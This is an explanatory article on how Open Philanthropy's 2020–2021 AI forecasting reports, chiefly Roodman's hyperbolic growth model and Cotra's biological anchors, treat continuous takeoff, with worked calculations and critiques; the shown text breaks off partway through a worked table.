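# Continuity assumptions in Open Philanthropy's AI worldview investigations

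## What continuous takeoff means and what Open Philanthropy investigated

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects to matching and then surpassing humans at nearly all cognitive work. A *continuous takeoff* has no large jumps, so slightly weaker systems exist before each powerful one. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, published four long reports in 2020 and 2021 on when very powerful AI might arrive and whether it could speed up economic growth. The reports are mostly about dates and growth rates. Where they include smooth progress, it is an assumption in a model, though readers have often taken the reports as a case for continuous takeoff.

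### When, how fast, and whether in jumps

Discussions of advanced AI often merge three questions: when it will arrive, how quickly it will then improve, and whether it will improve in jumps. Forecasts of the arrival date are called *timelines*. Many of them concern *transformative AI* (TAI), which would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters often express this as roughly tenfold faster economic growth. Others concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

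Knowing when TAI will arrive tells us very little about how quickly or continuously it will develop. TAI could arrive in 2090, after decades of slow progress, and still go from clever assistant to far beyond human ability in a week. It could also arrive in 2030 as the latest in a long run of yearly models, each a little better than the last. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration alone. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration doesn't determine whether there are intermediate systems along the way, since even an eight-month takeoff could pass through a hundred of them.

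Even Open Philanthropy mixes these questions. Its October 2024 list of staff writings puts Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds under "AI timelines". Joe Carlsmith, who came to lead the team behind most of this research, sorts it more usefully. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says the team's early summary of its hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He puts only the 2023 report under "fast", and all four reports from 2020 and 2021 under "soon" or "big".

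### Christiano's test and the case against it

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a measurable test for slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018). He described the old disagreement as one between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration, and called the second slow takeoff. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. Recent growth has been far slower. World output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to figures in Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, one of the four reports.

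History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts looked for cases in which gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubled over some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Neither exception is strong evidence against the pattern, because estimates for periods that early are sparse and speculative. Roodman's series has no data point between 10,000 and 5000 BC.

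Christiano argues for slow takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy and military power. The word "slow" is therefore misleading, because he expects AI to upend the world before the most powerful systems exist.

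The opposing view is that a small insight could produce a sudden leap. Human and chimpanzee brains are built much alike, yet only humans do science, so a modest change in design seems to have carried our ancestors over a threshold. AI might cross a similar one when a researcher finds a missing ingredient, or when a system becomes good enough to improve itself. Systems just short of the threshold might be of little use, in which case there would be no economic warning of the jump. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for such a jump. People who expect a slow takeoff answer that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every step, so their near misses would be useful too. This is a strong reply to the chimpanzee analogy but a weaker one to the possibility of a missing ingredient, which nobody can rule out in advance.

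Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent defender of the sudden view, also objects to the test. Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth going from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect to see such growth rates at all: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". Even if he is wrong about that, measuring takeoff by output has a problem. AI abilities could rise steadily for years while regulation and slow adoption held GWP growth near its usual rate. If superhuman systems then arrived and output exploded, the takeoff would count as fast even though the technology had improved steadily.

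### A smooth curve can be very steep

The word "slow" can mislead in a second way, as a simple calculation shows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, while AI output starts at 1.4 and triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
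|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
| 1 | 102.0 | 4.2 | 106.2 | 5% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 12.6 | 116.6 | 10% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 37.8 | 143.9 | 23% |
| 4 | 108.2 | 113.4 | 221.6 | 54% |
| 5 | 110.4 | 340.2 | 450.6 | 103% |

Output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, before the first one-year doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. AI output grows by the same factor every year, with no jump. Yet AI's share of the economy rises from about a tenth in year 2 to three quarters in year 5.

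If AI output instead quadruples each year and everything else stays the same, the total grows by only about 60% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff fails the test even though the curve is exactly as smooth as before. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that the dividing line in this simple model is roughly a tripling each year. The test therefore measures steepness at least as much as smoothness, and a forecaster who believes in continuous progress can expect a "fast" takeoff in Christiano's sense without contradiction.

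### A funder in need of numbers

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has since helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Its staff choose causes by their importance, how little money they already attract, and how much additional money could achieve. Unlike the importance of malaria, which can be measured by counting the sick, the importance of advanced AI depends on whether and when anyone builds it.

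In a 2016 post, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Three years later, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he announced a programme to identify debatable views that drove the choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the view that TAI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He had put that chance above 10% in 2016.

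Open Philanthropy was holding funds in reserve until it had more confidence in its priorities, and it thought it reasonably likely that more than half of its capital would eventually go to improving the long-term future. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the new research was crucial for deciding that split. A probability would help with this decision in a way that an essay would not. For example, a grant that is useful only if TAI arrives before 2040 is worth five times as much to a funder who puts that chance at 50% as to one who puts it at 10%.

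The work proved harder than the team had expected, so it narrowed its agenda. By 2020 it was working only on timelines, specifically on whether there was a strong case that TAI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. This largely explains why the reports that followed contain so little about jumps. They were meant to determine whether TAI was near enough to matter to a grantmaker, and a smooth trend was convenient for that purpose.

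Luke Muehlhauser, another staff member, later advised researchers in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022) to aim for a "bottom-line quantitative answer, even though it's unjustified in many ways", and to expect to revise it. Carlsmith recalls that the model for publication was GiveWell's public analyses of malaria nets. A thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff should be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out the error.

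### Who wrote the reports, and for whom they speak

Karnofsky's first plan allowed contractors or grantees to write the reports, but Open Philanthropy's own staff and advisers wrote all four. Ajeya Cotra was a research analyst there, and Tom Davidson had joined specifically for this work. David Roodman, an adviser employed there since 2015, was not officially on the worldview investigations team, though Carlsmith says that a similar impulse lay behind Roodman's report. Open Philanthropy later paid for outside research of this kind with a grant of $188,558 to the research group Epoch, described in its *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations*.

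The authors published under their own names and spoke for themselves. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked people not to circulate her charts widely because the conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view". When it introduced its 2024 list, Open Philanthropy stated that it still had no institutional view on AI and that its program staff often disagreed. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, was not wholly persuaded by Cotra's disclaimer. He remarked that her supposedly informal document ran to 169 pages and would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. An individual's estimate can influence funding without becoming official policy.

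Davidson wrote the two 2021 reports. The first, which he introduced in Davidson (2021), *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, forecasts AGI. The second is about *explosive growth*, which means gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Both dates come from Open Philanthropy's index of publications.

| Author | Date | Question |
|---|---|---|
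| Roodman | 15 June 2020 | Does the long history of world output suggest that growth will keep accelerating? |
| Cotra | 18 September 2020 (draft) | How much computation would it take to train a transformative model, and when could somebody afford it? |
| Davidson | 25 March 2021 | How likely is AGI by a given year, judging by past research efforts and setting aside the technical details of AI? |
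| Davidson | 17 June 2021 | Could AI cause explosive growth by 2100? |

Carlsmith's 2020 study of how much computing power it takes to match the human brain belongs to the same series. Muehlhauser put the series at about 1,185 pages, including that study and all the appendices. Davidson has since left for the research organisation Forethought, in early 2025, and Carlsmith for the AI company Anthropic, in November 2025. Cotra now works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution in *It's Crunch Time*.

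### Three kinds of continuity, and a feedback loop

"AI progress is continuous" can mean several things, and a model can assume one of them without addressing the others. The following sections therefore cover how each of the four reports treats input continuity, capability continuity, impact continuity and AI feedback.

*Input continuity* is the assumption that spending, chips and algorithms improve along smooth trends. Someone learning Spanish has continuous inputs if she adds ten minutes to her weekly study every month, but her inputs would jump if she moved to Madrid. In AI, the main input is the computation used to train a system, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. To account for better algorithms, forecasters also use *effective compute*, which is physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained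 from those algorithms. If a training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP and its algorithms are five times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in last year's terms.

*Capability continuity* is the assumption that AI abilities rise smoothly as effective compute rises. Evidence that inputs grow smoothly cannot by itself establish this, because steady inputs can produce a sudden change in ability. For example, a child learning to ride a bicycle may practise for half an hour every day and fall off every day, until one afternoon she can ride. The argument from chimpanzees and humans challenges capability continuity, but not the trends in spending and chips.

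Even if abilities rise gradually, their effects may not. *Impact continuity* is the assumption that economic and social effects keep pace with abilities, so that smaller effects come before large ones. An apprentice cook fits this assumption because he is useful chopping onions long before he can run a kitchen. A medical student does not, because she may not practise as a doctor until she qualifies, even though she knows nearly as much the week before. Christiano's test is based on output, so it directly measures impact.

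*AI feedback* occurs when AI speeds up the research and investment that produce better AI. Davidson's slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe two such loops. In one, AI that automates more tasks earns more and attracts more investment. In the other, AI speeds up chip research and makes computation cheaper. Feedback can make takeoff faster without introducing a jump. In the example of the growing economy, raising the growth of AI output from a yearly tripling to a quadrupling would be enough for takeoff to count as fast instead of slow.

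## Roodman's 2020 model of accelerating world output

The earliest of the four reports is a study of economic history with very little about AI. David Roodman collected estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, fitted a single equation to them, and extrapolated it. Its median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks.

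Roodman explained the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* and gave the mathematics in a longer paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). In May 2026 he posted a version of the paper to arXiv with a new abstract. Its title page is still dated 15 June 2020, its data still end in 2019, and its main results are the same.

### Growth that speeds up with size

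An economy that grows exponentially expands by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. World output hasn't behaved like that. Its earliest doublings perhaps took millennia, and the latest took 19 years. Roodman therefore uses a form of *hyperbolic growth*, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

- Y is GWP, and dY/dt is the speed at which it is rising at a given moment.
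- s combines the share of output that people reinvest with how productive that investment is.
- B is the scale effect, which sets how strongly the size of the economy raises its growth rate.
- δ is a constant percentage gain or loss each year, whatever the size of the economy. It is negative if knowledge and equipment decay.

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B + δ. If B is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster.

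When δ = 0, doubling output multiplies Y^B, and therefore the growth rate, by 2^B. The next doubling then takes 2^(−B) times as long. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which makes each doubling about 0.68 times as long as the one before. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years, then 8.8, then 6.0, then 4.1. The infinitely many doublings after 2019 would take about 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060. In general, output that starts at Y₀ becomes infinite after 1/(sB·Y₀^B) years.

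In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population. It fitted two thousand years of data well and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve failed within a decade of publication, because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. The growth rate has since halved.

### Adding chance

History also contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman adds a random term:

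dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dW is a tiny random push, independent of all earlier ones, and σ sets the typical size of the pushes. Each push changes Y, which affects the growth rate, so the effects of early pushes compound. Roodman plots twenty simulated histories that all start from the real output of 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for output at each date. Roodman hoped it would also show that an explosion was possible without being inevitable.

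Roodman chose this random term largely for convenience. A change of variable turns the equation into one that financial economists already use, with exact formulas for the probabilities. However, B then fixes how the size of the shocks changes as the economy grows, which may misrepresent how turbulent history was. The shocks also add up to a jagged but continuous path, so even bad luck never makes output jump in this model.

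The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Population figures up to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Where ancient incomes are missing, Roodman assumes they rose in step with population. He then looks for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the observed series most probable, predicting each observation from the one before it. He gives the most ancient observations a third as much weight as modern ones.

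### What the fit found

The estimate of B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and the data are strongly inconsistent with constant exponential growth. The estimate of δ is so close to zero that omitting it barely changes the hand calculation. Most of the real series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Even with randomness included, the model still predicts an explosion. Starting from 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

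The date does depend on which data go in:

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. Starting in 10,000 BCE excludes the period before language, when ideas spread differently. Using data at ten-year intervals reduces the influence of short-term fluctuations, which would bias B downwards.

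The percentile result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Roodman fitted the model to the same series he then compared it with. He also ran a harder test, in which he predicted each observation using only earlier data. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while all four values since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the model were right, the errors would be scattered at random, but neighbouring errors tend to go in the same direction. Growth sped up more suddenly in the Industrial Revolution than the model predicted, and has been steadier since then than it predicted.

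The abstract of Roodman's 2020 draft mentioned both misses and called the model the first internally consistent model of world economic history. The 2026 abstract omits these points, though the misses are still in the body of the paper. It contrasts an "inside view", in which slowing population growth and the end of catch-up growth bring world growth down to 2.5% a year or less, with the "outside view" from the long historical record.

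The recent miss matters most for the forecast. With Roodman's estimates, the equation gives growth of about 7% for 2019, while his data show about 3%. His median explosion year of 2047 is therefore earlier than the 2060 from the hand calculation, which started from the actual growth rate. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding 19 years of data made it 16 years later.

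### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Roodman thinks an infinity shows where a model stops applying, because something it leaves out has become important. He names three candidates. New ideas take time to spread, whereas in the equation each one can raise output everywhere at once. People would change how much they save and invest if the economy began to explode. Production also needs energy and natural resources, which are limited.

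The first of these would only turn infinite output into extremely large output. To explore the third, Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs, including slowly renewing natural resources that production uses up. Output accelerates as before until the boom exhausts the resources, and then it falls to zero. He picked the numbers for illustration, so the simulation isn't evidence that a collapse is coming, but it shows that a model can reproduce the past acceleration in output without predicting that output will become infinite.

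Both outcomes reflect instability. When growth depends on the size of the economy, a setback lowers later growth and good luck raises it, so small differences widen. If δ is negative, there is a threshold below which decay outweighs growth. In the fit that begins in 1 million BCE with yearly modern data, the threshold is $77 million of output and humanity starts at $50 million. About 98% of the histories that start there never take off. Roodman concludes that "the human project is intrinsically unstable" and that output might one day spike, plunge or do both. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

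This reading is more careful than a forecast of infinity, but it relies on the same estimate of B. Roodman also argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth, because everybody can use a new idea at once and a richer world can pay for more ideas. Davidson's June 2021 report examines that theory and whether AI could restart the acceleration. But if growth rates rose in a few separate steps, the steady growth of recent decades needs no special explanation, and the case for instability is weaker.

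### One process or several

Roodman's main continuity assumption is that a single process, with the same four constants, generated twelve thousand years of world output. When he plots the series with both axes suitably rescaled, it lies close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fits two million years of output with three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson finds the move to industry smoother than the move to farming. He suggests, as a weak inference, that a new mode might appear within the next century, with output doubling in days.

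Hanson's curve has no literal break either. In the version that adds the modes together, all of them exist from the beginning, and each new one is too small to notice until it outgrows the rest. The change can still be very abrupt. If a new sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every ten days, it needs fewer than seven doublings, or about 66 days, to match everything else. The economy would go straight from doubling every 19 years to doubling in weeks, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

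In Roodman's equation with δ = 0 and no random shocks, a four-year doubling always ends before the first one-year doubling begins if B is no more than 2. At B = 0.55, more than five years separate the two. Extending Roodman's curve therefore produces a slow takeoff, but this isn't evidence for one, because he assumed smoothness before looking at any data.

The equation also has no variable for computing power, algorithms or AI ability, so it has no bearing on input continuity or capability continuity. It models only output, where impact continuity would show up. In the equation, more output of any kind leads to faster growth, and feedback from AI is not modeled separately.

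### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (September 2020) criticizes the idea that growth had been accelerating smoothly since the beginning of farming. Garfinkel wrote nearly all of it before Roodman's report came out, and his main target was a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which fits hyperbolic growth to population. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend and thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

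Much of Garfinkel's case concerns data quality. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman took his figures for those millennia from the same atlas as Kremer, so his data have the same problem. Even taken at face value, the numbers don't clearly show accelerating growth. When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population before 1700, his range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. He also doubts that one equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial economies, which grew for such different reasons.

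Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the comments with a rough calculation. In Roodman's series, output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. The same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied output by about 13,000, but in the series it grew about fiftyfold. If those figures are right, growth must have sped up well before factories. But if output only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which is much easier to believe. Christiano conceded that the estimates for the year 1 could easily be wrong by enough to make that difference.

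He still preferred a smooth process as the simpler starting assumption, and argued that three exponentials fit very badly after 1500, where the data are better. Garfinkel replied that those centuries can't settle the matter, since a transition lasting a few hundred years would also look like acceleration. Both sides therefore expect the same curve in the only period with usable data.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel's essay often tests whether B equals 1, Kremer's estimate, although any value above zero leads to infinite output at a finite date. Garfinkel agreed that this was a fair criticism. Roodman's paper also partly addresses data quality. He scaled the older figures up and then down, adjusting the oldest most, which changes growth between the years 1 and 1700 by a factor of about 1.6. The estimate of B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This suggests that the overall acceleration is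 robust, but it is weaker evidence that the acceleration was smooth, because the estimate probably depends heavily on the surge after 1700, which Garfinkel never disputed.

Roodman conceded that historical "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic". Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, still judged the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The two sides disagree less about the future. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's separate eras also lead to an enormous acceleration, and Garfinkel accepted that two past jumps in the growth rate would, taken alone, make another more likely than not.

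## Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report

Unlike Roodman's equation, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) models AI explicitly. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, with a wide spread on either side. In the model, spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency all increase smoothly. But the model treats TAI as a threshold crossed on some date, and does not describe the years just before or after.

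Cotra defines a transformative model as a single trained neural network that would bring about TAI if many copies of it were at work. If one had existed in 2020, the economy would have doubled by about 2024. The network could be worse than people at some things and still count, as long as it automated a wide enough range of work.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra recalled a 1990s tradition of comparing computers with brains to forecast AGI, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. They expected AGI between about 2010 and 2030, once a computer as powerful as the brain cost around $1,000. Cotra thought they had left out the cost of finding the right program to run on that computer. In modern AI, developers find the program by training, so her report estimates the cost of training.

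Cotra could have extended a trend in what AI can do instead of using computation, but people disagree about how to measure AI's abilities. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and that transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others told her that AI had already mastered vision, hearing and language, and needed only a couple of years to combine them. Computation has an agreed unit, but her model has no scale of ability between the systems of 2020 and a transformative one.

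### From a brain to a training run

Cotra starts from Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the brain's computing power. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each passes on a signal roughly once a second. If reproducing one signal takes 1 to 10 FLOP, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons also process information internally, but synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so this processing would account for most of the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse.

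Many people find this way of estimating the brain's computation too simple for such a mysterious organ. Cotra told Filan that Carlsmith looked for places where the brain might be doing much more computation and thought most of them implausible. The estimate could still be off by a couple of orders of magnitude. She considers it her most important input because every anchor depends on it.

An artificial network might need more computation than a brain to do the same work. Cotra judges how much more by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts. Cameras are still bulkier and costlier than eyes for the detail they capture. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but cost far more to make. She settles on ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one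 second. In one subjective second, a language model processes about three or four words of text.

Training also depends on how many *parameters* the network has, meaning the adjustable values that training sets. Going by the networks of 2020, Cotra expects about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then calculates:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the network does per subjective second.
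- H is the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds the network has to act before anybody can tell whether it did well.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K × P^α is the number of attempts it has to learn from. In Cotra's examples K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many attempts.

As an example, Cotra estimates the cost of a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. People need about an hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the network would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F at 10¹¹ and P at 3 × 10⁹. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would have cost $200 million in 2020, which could explain why nobody had done it.

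### How long a model waits for feedback

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was horizon length, which is how long a model must work before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. One that plays the strategy game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and one that solves textbook problems may work for an hour before it can check its answer. Evolution needed far longer for each trial, because an animal had to grow up before it could reproduce.

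A transformative model may need a long horizon if it has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Our ability to learn efficiently probably evolved over generations that lasted months or years, so Cotra infers that a network might need trials of similar length to acquire it.

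Developers might also find shortcuts. They could reward good intermediate steps, much as adults praise a child for doing homework that will only be useful years later. They could train a model on short pieces of reasoning and chain these together. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to long ones, as a network that has truly learned arithmetic could add numbers of any length.

A calculation in the report shows how strongly training compute depends on the mix of short and long tasks. Suppose 80% of a model's training examples involve tasks one second long, 80% of the rest involve tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then about 15 minutes. If each share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

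### Six anchors and a remainder

Cotra divides horizon lengths into three ranges and treats each as a separate hypothesis, or anchor, about how much compute training would require. Three further anchors use other biological quantities. She weights each anchor by the probability she assigns to its being roughly right.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
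| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's development from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
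| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

For the neural network anchors, Cotra draws each input from a range instead of using single values. Her central values for the medium horizon multiply to about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which is several times the median in the table. This gap is small compared with the range of the model's overall estimate, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

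The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds. The total, 10²⁴ FLOP, is only about ten times what it took to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft program from 2019. Existing models need far more examples than children do, so Cotra multiplies the total by a thousand, and a later correction raises the median to 10²⁸. For the evolution anchor, she assumes 10²¹ worm-like ancestors alive at any time, each doing 10,000 FLOP per second, for 10¹⁶ seconds.

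The genome anchor assumes that a compact set of instructions can specify a large brain, since the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. But nobody in 2020 knew how to build networks that way, and if the anchor were right, the video-game learner would have cost less than $3 million. Earlier attempts at that kind of learning had achieved little, so Cotra gives this anchor a low weight.

The last 10% covers the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little. Cotra sees no good case for putting this probability at 50% or more. All of AlphaStar's training used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the first animals with neurons.

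Cotra also adjusts the anchors because nobody had yet trained a transformative model. If AlphaStar's budget had been enough, somebody would probably have done so. She therefore rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduces the probability of values from there up to 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

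Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise. Equal weights would hardly change the chance of TAI within 30 years, but would considerably change the chance within five or ten. People who expected TAI very soon complained that she had trusted markets too much and almost ruled out their view in advance. That fairly describes the correction, though she left some probability on training runs that companies could already have paid for.

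### When the computation becomes affordable

Three trends bring the compute requirement within reach: better algorithms reduce it, cheaper chips provide more compute per dollar, and companies spend more. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023) collects what Cotra wrote about each.

To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a study by two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown. It found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers couldn't work on that goal directly and might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. In her model, the computation required halves every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years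 for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also limited the total reduction for each anchor, from a factor of 100 for the anchor needing the least computation to 100,000 for evolution.

These numbers rest on little evidence. Cotra wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the model's four main components, and told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits. Scott Alexander's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), found her forecasts close on prices and spending but much too slow on algorithms.

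Cotra forecast that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it reached about a millionth of its starting level. That is half as many orders of magnitude as it fell in the previous 75 years. She thought chips were running into diminishing returns, but new technologies such as optical computing might take over. She called her price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she hadn't talked to hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts.

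Cotra projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, doubling about every six months from 2020, and then grow more slowly. She reasoned that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project, including perhaps $100 billion on the final training run. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she chose with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in mind. Her best guess was that spending would reach this cap around 2050.

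For each year, the model estimates how much computation the largest project could buy and the probability that this would be enough to train transformative AI (TAI). According to Epoch AI's summary, the probability of TAI reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and moved it to 2040 in 2022.

The answer for 2036 mattered most to Open Philanthropy. It was 18%, above the 10% that Karnofsky had named in 2016. But it moves a long way with the inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists results from Cotra's conservative and aggressive settings beside her best guess:

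| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Outside forecasters disagreed with Cotra even about the trends. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. Hadshar put their forecasts into the model, left Cotra's training requirements unchanged, and got a median TAI date of about 2090. The forecasters gave TAI by 2070 less than a 4% chance, while the model with their inputs gave about 35%, so most of them evidently didn't accept the rest of the model either.

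### One crossing date worked by hand

The calculation for a single anchor can be done by hand. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020, and this requirement halves every two years until it reaches a thousandth of that value. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and that amount doubles every 2.5 years. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and in Cotra's spreadsheet that cost also doubles every 2.5 years.

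| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.3 × 10³³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 9.4 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $4 billion | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $16 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
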